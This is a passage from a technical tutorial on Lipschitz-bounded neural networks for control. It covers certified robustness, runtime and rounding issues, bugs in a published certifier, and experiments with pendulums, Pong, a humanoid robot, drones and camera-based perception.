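| SegCertify | 0.17 | 38.9% | 60 | 60 seconds |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 seconds |

Given enough runs, smoothing certifies more pixels, especially at the larger radius. This may be partly because it uses an unconstrained network, which can be more accurate. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same bounded network on smaller photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 runs per image to do better than the Lipschitz certificate.

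The perturbations in the street scenes are extremely small. A perturbation of ε = 0.1, spread evenly over a 1024×1024 colour image, changes each value by about 1/70 of a grey level. The certificate is conservative because it allows for any combination of score changes up to L · ε, including some that no change in the image could produce. In attacks on 500 pet photographs, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as ε grew.

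For small objects, the guarantee can be weak. Massena and colleagues also trained a network to find polyps in images from inside the bowel, and calculated an upper limit on the share of polyp pixels it could miss under attack. This limit averages 61% at ε = 0.1 and 87% at ε = 0.3. With a similar certificate for pedestrians, the network could still miss more than half of a person's pixels.

An on-board computer can calculate how many pixels might change from their current class, in the whole image or in a chosen part of it, even without knowing the correct classes. Checking a chosen part is useful for steering because the changed pixels could all lie along the edge of the lane. If at most 50 pixels near that edge can change, an engineer still has to work out how far they could shift the estimated lane position.

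## Speed and numerical soundness of the running code

A network's running time matters in a control loop, although it doesn't affect benchmark scores. It limits the sample rate, which is how often the computer can issue a new command. It also adds a delay, during which the vehicle keeps moving while the network processes an image.

### Sample rate and delay

Suppose the plant x′ = 1.2x + u takes one step every 10 milliseconds. If the policy issues a new command at every step, the loop is stable for policy slopes between −2.2 and −0.2, and the best slope limits the deviation to 1.2ε.

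Now suppose the computer issues a command only every 100 milliseconds and holds it in between. During those ten steps, an offset grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and a constant command of 1 moves the state by about 26. The plant therefore follows x′ = 6.2x + 26u from one command to the next. Only slopes between about −0.28 and −0.20 stabilize it, and even with the best of them, the state can deviate by up to 6.2ε.

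A delay can make the loop unstable even at the full sample rate. If the policy u = −0.7x acts on a measurement that is one step old, offsets eventually shrink by a factor of 0.84 per step instead of 0.5, and if the measurement is two steps old, they grow. The policy u = −1.2x, which had the smallest deviation without delay, makes the loop unstable with a delay of only one step.

A computer can raise the sample rate by starting on a new image before it has finished the last one, but this doesn't shorten the delay. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 centimetres during a delay of 10 milliseconds, 2 metres during 100 milliseconds and 200 metres during 10 seconds.

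### Timing single layers

*LipKernel* compares the running times of its convolutional layers with those of two designs that work in the Fourier domain, the Sandwich layer and the orthogonal layer based on the Cayley transform. It times single layers with random weights on a laptop with an Intel i7 processor, varying the number of channels, the image size and the kernel size. Each reported time is an average over ten random initializations.

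| Layer | Fastest settings | Slowest settings |
|---|---|---|
| LipKernel | Under 1 millisecond | About 100 milliseconds |
| Sandwich and orthogonal | About 10 milliseconds | Over 10 seconds |

The Fourier layers were roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower, and their times rose steeply with the number of channels and the image size. Kernel size had little effect on speed for any of the designs.

The paper compares a control sample rate of 100 Hz (commands per second) for LipKernel with 0.1 Hz for Fourier layers. The 0.1 Hz figure matches the slowest Fourier layers, which took about 10 seconds, but the slowest LipKernel layers took about 100 milliseconds, which allows only 10 Hz. If both designs were slowest at the same setting, the fair comparison there is 10 Hz against 0.1 Hz.

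These rates are also for a single layer. Not counting the time for the camera and the motor, a network with ten layers that take 10 milliseconds each would run at 10 Hz, and one with ten small layers that take 1 millisecond each would run at 100 Hz.

Shorter running times also save energy. *LipKernel* notes that computing, and running neural networks in particular, uses a growing share of mobile robots' power.

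### Storing the constrained weights

Much of the measured speed gap may come from matrix inversions that don't need to be repeated. *LipKernel* describes Fourier-domain evaluation as inverting matrices each time the network runs, so the measured times probably include these inversions. But Brau and colleagues note that a program can store the constrained matrices after training, so that each run needs only the Fourier transforms and the multiplication by these matrices.

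We can roughly estimate how many multiplications this could save in a layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 image, where symmetry leaves 544 distinct frequencies.

| Work for one image | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 3×3 convolution | 38 million |
| Cayley layer: matrix inversions | 570 million |
| Cayley layer: multiplying by the matrices | 9 million |
| Cayley layer: Fourier transforms in both directions | 2 million |

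The inversions account for about 98% of the Cayley layer's multiplications. Without them, the layer needs 11 million, fewer than the ordinary convolution. By this count, storing the matrices could remove most of the gap, or even reverse it.

However, the count excludes memory use. The 544 stored matrices take up about 18 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, compared with 0.15 megabytes for the 3×3 kernel. In a control loop, images arrive one at a time, so the processor has to read all 18 megabytes for each image. If its memory delivers 20 gigabytes per second, this takes about 0.9 milliseconds per layer. For a 128×128 image, the matrices grow to 273 megabytes and take 14 milliseconds to read, while the kernel stays the same size. LipKernel may therefore keep a clear advantage for large images, but only timings with stored matrices can show how large.

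The ratio may also differ on a graphics processor, which can invert many small matrices in parallel. Hu and colleagues report training times for one pass through ImageNet on eight Nvidia H100 processors. BRONet, which uses Fourier-domain convolutions and has 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt, which uses shifts instead and has a billion parameters, took 8.9 minutes.

BRONet's training time works out to about 250 images per second on each processor, including the weight updates. This rate doesn't give the time for a single image, because training processes images in large batches. If a processor finishes a batch of 250 images in one second, each result still takes a full second to reach the vehicle. But a trained network skips the updates, so it could run much faster than these figures suggest.

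### Methods that repeat the work for every image

Storage does not speed up skew orthogonal convolution, because the layer has to run its series of convolutions on each image. If the series stops after the fifth-power term, the layer needs five convolutions instead of one, so a layer that would otherwise run at 100 Hz runs at about 20 Hz.

A programmer could multiply the terms out into a single kernel, which would give the same result away from the image's edges. But five 3×3 kernels combine into one 11×11 kernel, which needs 121 multiplications per pixel and channel pair instead of 45.

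Randomized smoothing runs the whole network many times for each image. With 10,000 runs of 10 milliseconds each, one certificate takes 100 seconds. A graphics processor can process many noisy copies of the image at once, but the total amount of arithmetic stays the same.

Hu and colleagues say that smoothing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but that this is still too high for security-critical uses. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 images an hour, so a 0.1% rate would mean about 108 false certificates an hour. Running the network more times per image can lower this rate, but it adds to the delay.

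### False certificates from a published program

A Lipschitz certificate has no such failure rate in theory, but the theorems hold for exact real arithmetic. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and the program that computes the bound may contain bugs.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three flaws in the published program for GloRo, the training method that adds an artificial class:

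- A bug in the calculation of the layers' bounds could make them far too small for some networks.
- A bug in the final check could certify an image that lies exactly between two classes, at any perturbation size.
- Rounding could turn a tiny positive bound into zero, so that every answer appeared to be robust.

They demonstrated the bounds bug on an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy. They changed its weights in a way that triggers the bug but barely affects the network's true robustness. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images, so at least 87% of the 10,000 test images had false certificates. (The tutorial by Brau and colleagues wrongly puts the share with adversarial examples above 98.42%.)

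Someone could exploit this bug to make a network they publish look robust. The result should make an experienced user suspicious, because Tsuzuku and colleagues could change half of their ordinary network's answers by perturbing the inputs by less than 0.97. But a buyer who looks only at the reported score would not notice the problem.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Power iteration can return a bound that is too small even when the code has no bugs. It repeatedly applies the layer's matrix M and its transpose to a vector, then uses the resulting vector v to estimate the spectral norm as ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches v. The spectral norm is the largest such factor, so the estimate cannot exceed it.

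Gram iteration changes the matrix instead of a vector:

1. Replace M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n rounds, each singular value has been raised to the power 2ⁿ.
2. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest one.
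3. Take the square root n times to undo the squaring.

The result is never below the spectral norm. It approaches the norm because each squaring makes the largest singular value more dominant.

The table shows the results of both methods on the earlier map from (a, b) to (2a, b/2), whose spectral norm is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1).

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
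|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.458 | 2.062 |
| 1 | 1.996 | 2.002 |
| 2 | 1.99999 | 2.000004 |

Both converge quickly here, but power iteration depends on the starting vector. Starting from (0.001, 1), it gives only 0.69 after two rounds. Starting from (0, 1), it always gives 0.5, because the vector never turns towards the direction that the map doubles.

Underestimating the layer norms makes the Lipschitz bound L too small, and therefore makes the certified radius, which is the margin divided by √2 · L, too large. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1% too low, their product is about 10% too low and every radius is about 11% too large. Some of these radii may still be correct, since the product of the exact norms usually exceeds the true Lipschitz constant, but the computation no longer proves that they are.

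The convex potential layer (CPL) is especially sensitive to error in the estimated norm because its formula divides by the square of that estimate. If the estimate is 5% too low, the layer can stretch a vector by up to 22%. AOL, SLL and LipKernel layers avoid this problem because they don't estimate a norm by power iteration.

### A certifier with a proof about its code

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement for the GloRo certification program in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about code. The new program computes the Lipschitz bounds once, after training, and then uses them to check each output. Dafny has verified that the program certifies an output only if no change of size ε to the input can alter the predicted class. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.

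The program stores numbers as exact fractions and makes every approximation in the safe direction. Gram iteration would soon produce enormous numbers, so the program rescales the matrix after each round and truncates its entries to 16 decimal places. It then adds an upper limit on the resulting error to the bound.

The code computes square roots with Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. If the first guess is too high, all later ones are too. For √2, starting from 2, the next three guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, while the true value is 1.41421.

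The number of Gram rounds matters because the remaining error multiplies across layers. The worst case for a 128×128 matrix is when all its singular values are equal. In that case, five rounds overestimate the norm by 7.9%, which compounds to 83% over eight layers. Eleven rounds reduce the eight-layer overestimate to about 1%. In the MNIST test, Tobler and colleagues also saw the share of certified images level off at 11 rounds.

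They trained networks with GloRo's method and certified them with the new program. Fashion MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Images | Clean | ε | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 0.3 | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.1% | 0.25 | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The older program's figures for the same networks are at most 0.22 percentage points higher. Its flaws therefore made little difference for normally trained networks, and the proof barely lowered certified accuracy. On MNIST, the new program certified 95.74% of the answers, whether correct or not, and attacks failed to change 97.46%.

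Checking one output takes about 8 milliseconds, including reading and printing it, so the check fits within the 33 milliseconds between two camera images. The long calculation of the bounds happens before deployment.

The program doesn't yet handle convolutional layers. It accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which helps explain the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be straightforward to add and think the program could be extended to convolutions.

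Computing a convolution's bound from its full matrix would take far too long, because the running time of each round of Gram iteration grows with the cube of the matrix's width. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, about four times as many as Fashion MNIST images, and the calculation took almost 60 times as long. A layer with 64 channels on a 32×32 image has 65,536 inputs, so at the same rate its bound would take about 20 years. With circular padding, the program could instead apply Gram iteration to the small matrix at each frequency.

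### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof covers the certification program but assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. In fact the network rounds, and rounding errors are largest in low-precision formats such as bfloat16, which uses 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, while 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000002 apart.

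Suppose a policy has a Lipschitz bound of L = 10 degrees per unit of image distance and outputs its steering angle in bfloat16. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image by 1/255, so the bound allows the angle to change by at most 0.04 degrees. But if the exact angle is close to a rounding threshold, the rounded output can jump by 0.125 degrees, which violates the bound.

An engineer can repair the guarantee by adding an allowance for rounding. If every output is within η of its exact value, a single command changes by at most L · ε + 2η. For a classifier, rounding can affect both top scores, on the original image and on the changed one, so the certified radius becomes

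r = (M − 4η) / (√2 · L).

With a margin M of 0.7, L = 1 and η = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.49 to 0.47. Proving a value for η is harder because it has to cover every rounding step in every layer. Tobler and colleagues leave this to future work.

Rounding the weights can also increase L. Converting to bfloat16 can change each weight by up to 0.4%, so an orthogonal matrix is no longer exactly orthogonal. If a network applies 100 such matrices and rounding raises the spectral norm of each by 0.1%, the product of the norms is 1.105 instead of 1.

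Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, which they present as an advantage because modern processors are faster in low precision. LiResNet, which uses power iteration, occasionally produced numbers too large for the format, so they trained it in 32-bit precision. BRONet can't fully benefit from low precision either, because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which common software stores as pairs of 32-bit numbers. Hu and colleagues don't say which precision they used to compute LipNeXt's certificates. Brau and colleagues warn that with such training, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

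Engineers also commonly speed up a network on a small on-board computer by converting it to lower precision, often 8-bit integers. Each conversion changes the weights, so they have to recompute the Lipschitz bound from the converted weights and find a new allowance for rounding error in that computer's arithmetic.

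## Experiments with bounded networks as controllers

A network with a valid certificate and fast code can still be a poor controller. Most experiments on how well bounded networks control use reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns to collect as much reward as possible. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares bounded and unconstrained policies on two simulated tasks.

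### Swinging up a pendulum

In the first task, a motor with a torque limit of 1 newton metre has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. At every step, the policy loses reward for the pendulum's distance from upright, for its speed and, to a small extent, for the torque used. The networks are fully connected, with no convolutional layers, and read the pendulum's state directly rather than from images. For each Lipschitz bound L, Barbara and colleagues trained ten policies from different random initializations and tested them on 1,024 simulated pendulums.

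The best policy for this task abruptly switches the direction of the torque. The unconstrained policies learned such jumps, so a small measurement error can reverse the motor. Policies made of Sandwich layers with L = 4 change the torque more gradually, and their reward was only slightly lower, at −157 compared with −153 for the unconstrained policies.

The difference between the policies appeared under disturbances. With a delay of 0.1 seconds (two time steps), the bounded policy could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unconstrained one could not. The same happened when an attacker changed the measured state by up to 0.11 in ℓ2 distance, although the pendulum swayed a little under the bounded policy. If the network's output is the torque in newton metres, L = 4 limits the effect of this attack to 0.44 newton metres per step, whereas a full reversal of torque from one maximum to the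 other is a change of 2 newton metres.

Barbara and colleagues found that the pendulum stayed up in a demanding test against an attack that used the simulator's equations to plan 50 steps ahead. But this limit on the torque doesn't prove that the pendulum will stay up, and they didn't derive a stability condition for the loop, so it might still fall under another attack or from a starting position they didn't try.

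Robustness to delays and attacks fell steadily as the Lipschitz bound L increased. But L = 3 was so low that performance suffered even without disturbances. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the best policy switches abruptly, which a very smooth network can't approximate.

### Playing Pong from images

The second task is the video game Pong, in which the policy moves a paddle up and down to return a puck. The score is the number of goals scored minus the number conceded, and ranges from −21 to 21. The policies are convolutional networks that take greyscale images as input, so this task is closer than the first to a camera-driven control loop.

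Barbara and colleagues trained four policies for each design and each value of L, and played 20 games with each policy. They disturbed the images with random noise and with two kinds of attack, one limited in ℓ2 size and the other in how much it could change each pixel. The last three columns of the table show the smallest disturbance that made the policy lose on average, so higher is better. They don't state the unit, but random noise of 18.7 only makes sense in grey levels. Dividing the ℓ2 sizes by 255 converts them to the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

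| Layers | L | Steepest slope found | Score | Random noise | ℓ2 attack | Attack per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 20 | 7.62 | −9.3 | – | – | – |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
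| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 | 1.53 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 5 | 4.56 | 13.6 | 23.7 | 106 | 1.52 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 20 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 129 | 1.36 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |

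The Sandwich policies with L = 10 were the most robust to all three disturbances. They scored 19.6 according to the paper's text, almost as well as the unconstrained policies. Compared with the unconstrained policies, they tolerated about twice as much random noise, ℓ2 attacks more than ten times as large, and per-pixel changes more than five times as large.

Changes of 0.38 grey levels per pixel were enough to defeat the unconstrained policy. An 8-bit image stores only whole grey levels, so rounding would remove changes this small, and an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the camera has digitized the image. Defeating the best Sandwich policy took changes of 2.08 grey levels, which would survive in a stored image.

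The steepest slope found in the Sandwich policies with L = 10 is about a hundredth of that in the unconstrained policies, but they do not tolerate ℓ2 attacks a hundred times larger, as far as the test shows. One possible reason is that their scores for the different paddle movements are also closer together. A smaller slope helps less if this margin between scores shrinks too, as with image classifiers.

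The attack sizes are empirical measurements, and the true limits of robustness may be lower. Because nobody can differentiate through the game itself, the attack tries to change the network's output as much as possible on each image, whether or not this makes the controller concede a goal. An attacker who waits for the decisive moment might succeed with a smaller attack. Proving robustness would require large enough margins. If L refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, certifying a movement against an ℓ2 attack of 200 grey levels with L = 10 requires a margin of about 11. Barbara and colleagues report neither margins nor certified movements.

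### Why the layers differ at the same bound

With L = 20 or less, neither spectral normalization nor AOL ever produced a winning policy. At L = 60, their average scores were just above 1. The orthogonal and Sandwich policies won on average at every bound tested.

Part of the explanation is the gap between the proven bound and the steepest slope found. At L = 10, this slope was 2.78 for spectral normalization, 2.95 for AOL, 6.90 for Sandwich and 8.99 for the orthogonal layers. A designer who sets a limit of 10 therefore gets a much flatter policy with spectral normalization or AOL. The search may have missed steeper slopes, but they would have to be much steeper to close this gap.

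Raising L allowed the spectrally normalized policies to become steeper, but they still performed worse than the Sandwich policies. With L = 60, they reached a maximum slope of 24.7 and scored only 1.2, while Sandwich policies with a maximum slope of 4.16 scored 17.5. At L = 100, the two designs had almost the same maximum slope, but Sandwich scored over 5 points more and tolerated ℓ2 attacks twice as large. Maximum slope is an incomplete measure because a network can be steep at one image and too flat at most others.

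The spectrally normalized and AOL policies also learned extremely slowly, even when L was large enough for them to win. This fits the earlier finding that layers that shrink the signal also shrink the gradient. The orthogonal and Sandwich policies learned faster with larger L, and those with L = 5 may not have finished training. Barbara and colleagues kept the training settings that suit unconstrained networks, so different settings might help the bounded ones.

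At L = 10, the orthogonal policies came closer to their bound than the Sandwich policies but were less robust. Barbara and colleagues suggest that Sandwich networks can represent a larger set of functions with the same bound, because a layer may amplify its input if neighbouring layers compensate. At L = 20 and L = 100, however, the orthogonal policies withstood larger ℓ2 attacks. Small differences in the table may also be due to chance, since there were only four policies per setting.

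### Certifying the moves of a game

SortRL, a policy introduced in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2023), uses a kind of Lipschitz-bounded layer that differs from spectral normalization. It plays video games from images, but it is fully connected instead of convolutional. SortRL is an earlier exception to Barbara and colleagues' statement that, to their knowledge, spectral normalization was the only Lipschitz-bounded design tested in deep reinforcement learning.

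SortRL measures a disturbance by the largest change in any single value. Each neuron adds an offset to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are positive and add up to less than 1, so no step can enlarge the largest change. Training adjusts the offsets but not the weights. A move's certified radius is half the difference between the two highest scores.

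The layers are difficult to train by trial and error because their outputs need a correction that depends on the images the policy encounters, and those images change as the policy learns. Nie and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary network to play each game. They then trained the bounded network to copy the ordinary network's moves on 100,000 recorded images, using a loss function that also enlarges small margins.

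The table shows the scores in four games. The last column gives the share of moves that stay the same under any disturbance of up to one grey level per pixel.

| Game | Ordinary network, 1 grey level | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, 5 grey levels | SortRL moves certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
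| BankHeist | 29.5 | 1,324 | 1,318 | 99.69% |

SortRL still won every point in Pong under attacks of 5 grey levels per pixel, while the best Sandwich policy lost at about 2. SortRL's bound matches this type of attack, whereas the Sandwich bound uses ℓ2 distance. SortRL also learned from an already trained player and was trained for large margins, so the comparison doesn't show which layer is better.

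In Pong, if every move is certified against an attack of one grey level, the attack can't change the final score, provided any random events are the same. The first move is the same as it would be without the attack, so the second image shows the same scene. The second move is then also the same, and so on to the end of the game.

A single uncertified move breaks this chain. In RoadRunner, about one move in 5,000 has no certificate. If an attacker changes that move, the game may continue through scenes that didn't occur in the undisturbed run, which that run's certificates don't cover. The scores at 5 grey levels are also only measurements, because the table's certificates hold for only one grey level.

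Paddle movements are discrete, so a small disturbance can leave them unchanged, but it usually changes a steering angle slightly. The argument therefore doesn't apply to steering, where a proof has to include the plant.

SortRL also shows that a policy can be stable under attack and still fail on new levels. In the game Jumper, it scored 9.1 on its training levels and about 4.7 on new ones, and attacks of up to 5 grey levels hardly changed either score.

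### A walking robot

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested a bounded policy on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. The policy is a fully connected network that takes no images as input. It uses 49 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, to compute torque commands for twelve leg joints 250 times per second.

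Shin and colleagues aimed to prevent vibration. Policies that learn in a simulator often rely on rapid changes in torque that real motors can't follow. They used spectral normalization and multiplied the last weight matrix by a chosen factor, which sets the nominal Lipschitz bound. This bound isn't strictly proven because they estimated the norms by power iteration.

In simulation, a factor of 0.2 reduced the average change in torque between consecutive commands to about a third of an ordinary policy's. With a factor of 0.1, the limit was too tight here as well, and the policy failed to learn.

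On the real robot, the ordinary policy vibrated and failed to walk. The bounded policy walked forwards, turned, and did both at once without visible vibration, in tests of 5 seconds each. It followed the commanded speed less closely than a policy trained with a gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes during training but doesn't limit the weights. The mean squared speed error in forward walking was 0.032 for the bounded policy and 0.016 for the gradient-penalty policy. The bounded policy needed about a third less graphics memory to train.

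Spectral normalization worked in the walking task with a factor of 0.2 and failed in Pong with L = 20, but these numbers aren't comparable because the inputs and outputs have different units. The walking network also has only three weight matrices, so the signal passes through fewer layers that can shrink it.

The ordinary policy had followed its commands slightly better than the bounded one in simulation. Shin and colleagues also found that measurements such as torque changes didn't always predict whether a policy would vibrate on the robot, so they still had to test it on the hardware. This is a reason for caution about the pendulum and Pong results, which come only from simulations. The TOCABI trial didn't include attacks or a proof that the robot stays upright.

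According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier Lipschitz-constrained policies for humanoids were mainly meant to reduce oscillations and typically limited the response equally in all directions. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the network from those that only add a penalty to the training loss. A network trained with a penalty runs as fast as an ordinary one, but it has no guaranteed bound at inputs that training didn't cover. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) instead limits the weights of a policy that imitates an expert, and derives a robustness certificate against bounded errors in the measured state.

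### Drones with a bound in the stability proof

Two older trials on drones used the Lipschitz bound in a proof about the loop. In both, the network assists a conventional controller.

*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) addresses the extra lift that a drone experiences just above the ground, which makes precise landing hard. A fully connected network predicts this and other aerodynamic forces from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. The controller subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it requests. The network takes no images as input. A motion capture system with 17 cameras tracks markers on the drone to measure its position.

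The predicted force depends on the motor command, but the command also depends on the predicted force. The controller therefore uses its previous command to compute the next one. Suppose the required thrust is 10 and the predicted force is half the command. Starting from 10, the commands go to 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and eventually settle at 6.67. If the predicted force were twice the command, the commands would go to −10, 30 and −50, and never settle. Shi and colleagues use spectral normalization to keep the network's slope small enough for the commands to converge.

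Shi and colleagues also prove that the drone's position error shrinks to a limit proportional to the largest error in the predicted force. The Lipschitz bound affects this limit but doesn't determine how large the prediction error is. The theorem assumes that this error has a maximum over all relevant states and commands, and that the commands change little from one step to the next, which they justify with an approximate argument.

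In flight tests, the drone stopped 13 centimetres above the ground with the conventional controller, but landed when the network was added. When the drone flew an ellipse close to a table, the network reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres. Without spectral normalization, the network's outputs could cause a crash. Shi and colleagues don't say how often this happened, so the crashes suggest that bounding the network's Lipschitz constant helps, but not how much.

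In *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation*, Zhou, Pereida and colleagues (2021) had a commercial drone balance a pendulum on top of itself. They couldn't change the drone's built-in controller, so they used a small network to adjust the acceleration commands and make the drone respond like a simple model. A conventional controller designed for that model then balanced the pendulum. The network is fully connected, with orthogonal layers and GroupSort activations. It uses measured motion instead of images and keeps learning during the flight.

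Zhou and colleagues' theorem is a version of the small-gain condition. If γ is the largest factor by which the drone amplifies its commands, the adjusted drone is stable as long as L is below 1/γ. They estimated γ as 0.68 from the drone's response to test signals, which allows any L up to 1.47. They set L to 0.8, so the condition holds as long as the true γ is below 1.25. But the test signals may not include the one the drone amplifies most, so the true γ may be higher than 0.68.

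The proof holds for any learning rate. In a separate simulation, the control loop became unstable with an ordinary network when the learning rate was too high, but stayed stable with the bounded network at every rate tested.

While hovering, the drone stayed within a root-mean-square distance of 8 centimetres of its target, and the pendulum within 2 centimetres. Without the network, the same controller couldn't balance the pendulum. When the drone flew a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres, its error rose to 27 centimetres. Hovering at the centre would have given an error of 25 centimetres, so the drone may have lagged considerably behind its target. The theorem covers the drone and the network, but not the outer loop that balances the pendulum. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect of the remaining adaptation errors on that loop to future work.

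Schoellig and colleagues also list Lipschitz bounds as a way to achieve stability in controllers that use a neural network to model the plant. The landing drone fits this description better than the policies for Pong or walking, which were trained without such a model.

### From trials to use

None of these experiments shows a bounded network in regular use. The policies that took images as input played video games, and the networks on the walking robot and the drones received a small set of measurements. The only bounded convolutional policies were the ones for Pong, and they never controlled a physical machine. Barbara and colleagues name the transfer to real robots as an open question.

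## Checking the whole path from camera to command

A certificate for a convolutional network covers small changes in pixel values, but many disturbances while driving change the image a lot even though the road stays the same. For example, the sun may come out, rain may blur the lens, or a pothole may tilt the camera.

### Changes that pixel distance misjudges

The table compares three changes to a road image that contains the earlier black-and-white edge, 100 pixels tall.

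| Change | Pixels that change | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| A distant pedestrian, 4×2 pixels in size, disappears | 8, by 0.5 each | 1.4 |
| A slight blur turns the pixels on both sides of the edge dark grey and light grey | 200, by 0.25 each | 3.5 |
| The edge moves sideways by one pixel | 100, by 1 each | 10 |

The pedestrian's disappearance matters most but changes the image least. The one-pixel shift is about 24 times as large as 108/255, the largest of the usual test radii for CIFAR-10. Larger certified radii wouldn't solve the problem, because a certificate that covers the shift also covers the pedestrian's disappearance, so the network would have to give the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

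Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) make the same objection in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. A slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and a pixel bound wide enough to cover that change would be too loose to prove anything.

A pixel bound still covers sensor noise and small tampering, which models of the scene usually leave out. Engineers can also combine it with a model of the camera. Suppose vibration moves the edge by at most 0.05 pixels, which changes the image by at most 0.5. The earlier estimator, with its bound of 0.1 metres per unit of image distance, is then off by at most 5 centimetres. For a shift of a whole pixel, the worst-case error is 1 metre by the same calculation, though a real shift may have a much smaller effect.

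Other methods start from the scene and ask which images the camera could record.

### Limits on the perception error

The earlier calculation for a camera-driven vehicle assumed that the estimator is never more than 2 centimetres off on undisturbed images. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, show how to justify such a limit near positions where training images exist. They treat the camera and the network as a single function from the true position to the estimated one. The perception error is the difference between these two positions, and S limits how fast it can grow with distance from a training position.

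The estimator is reliable only near the training positions, and the vehicle stays near them only if the estimator is reliable, so Dean and colleagues prove both together. One example is the plant x′ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7 times the estimated position, where an error of e moves the vehicle by at most 1.4e. In this example, the error at training positions is at most 2 centimetres, S is 0.2, and with perfect estimates the vehicle would stay within 10 centimetres of a training position.

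1. At a distance D from the nearest training position, the error e is at most 2 + 0.2D centimetres.
2. An error of e increases the distance by at most 1.4e, so D is at most 10 + 1.4e.
3. Together, these give e ≤ 4 + 0.28e, so the error is at most 5.6 centimetres.
4. The vehicle therefore stays within 17.8 centimetres of the training positions, provided that S is valid out to this distance.

(The December 2019 version of the paper prints an error limit that leaves out the factor S in front of the 10 centimetres. The printed limit is too loose here, and it can be too small if S exceeds 1.)

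The method requires 1.4 · S < 1, so S must be below 0.71. If the estimator reports only a quarter of the true offset, the error has a slope of 0.75, the loop becomes x′ = 1.2x − 0.175x = 1.025x, and the vehicle slowly drifts away. Dean and colleagues prove that for a certain class of systems, any looser condition would allow an error function that makes the loop unstable.

S is a bound on the camera and network together, and the network's Lipschitz bound L can't replace it. If C is again the most the image can change per metre, the error's slope is at most L · C + 1, where the 1 accounts for the change in the true position. This bound is always at least 1, which is too large, because it ignores that the estimated and true positions normally move together.

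Dean and colleagues therefore estimate S from many images recorded around each training position. They take the steepest slope they observe and add a margin for the gaps between samples. The margin depends on a Lipschitz constant for the perception error, so a tighter bound on the network would help.

For example, let C be 10 units per metre. The Lipschitz bound for the error is 2 with L = 0.1 and 11 with a looser L = 1. The looser bound requires samples 5.5 times as close together to use the same part of the margin, so covering two position coordinates takes about 30 times as many images.

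The proof assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's state, so it doesn't cover a change in the weather. Dean and colleagues note that many of their results extend to image noise if its effect on the estimate is bounded. A Lipschitz bound provides such a limit.

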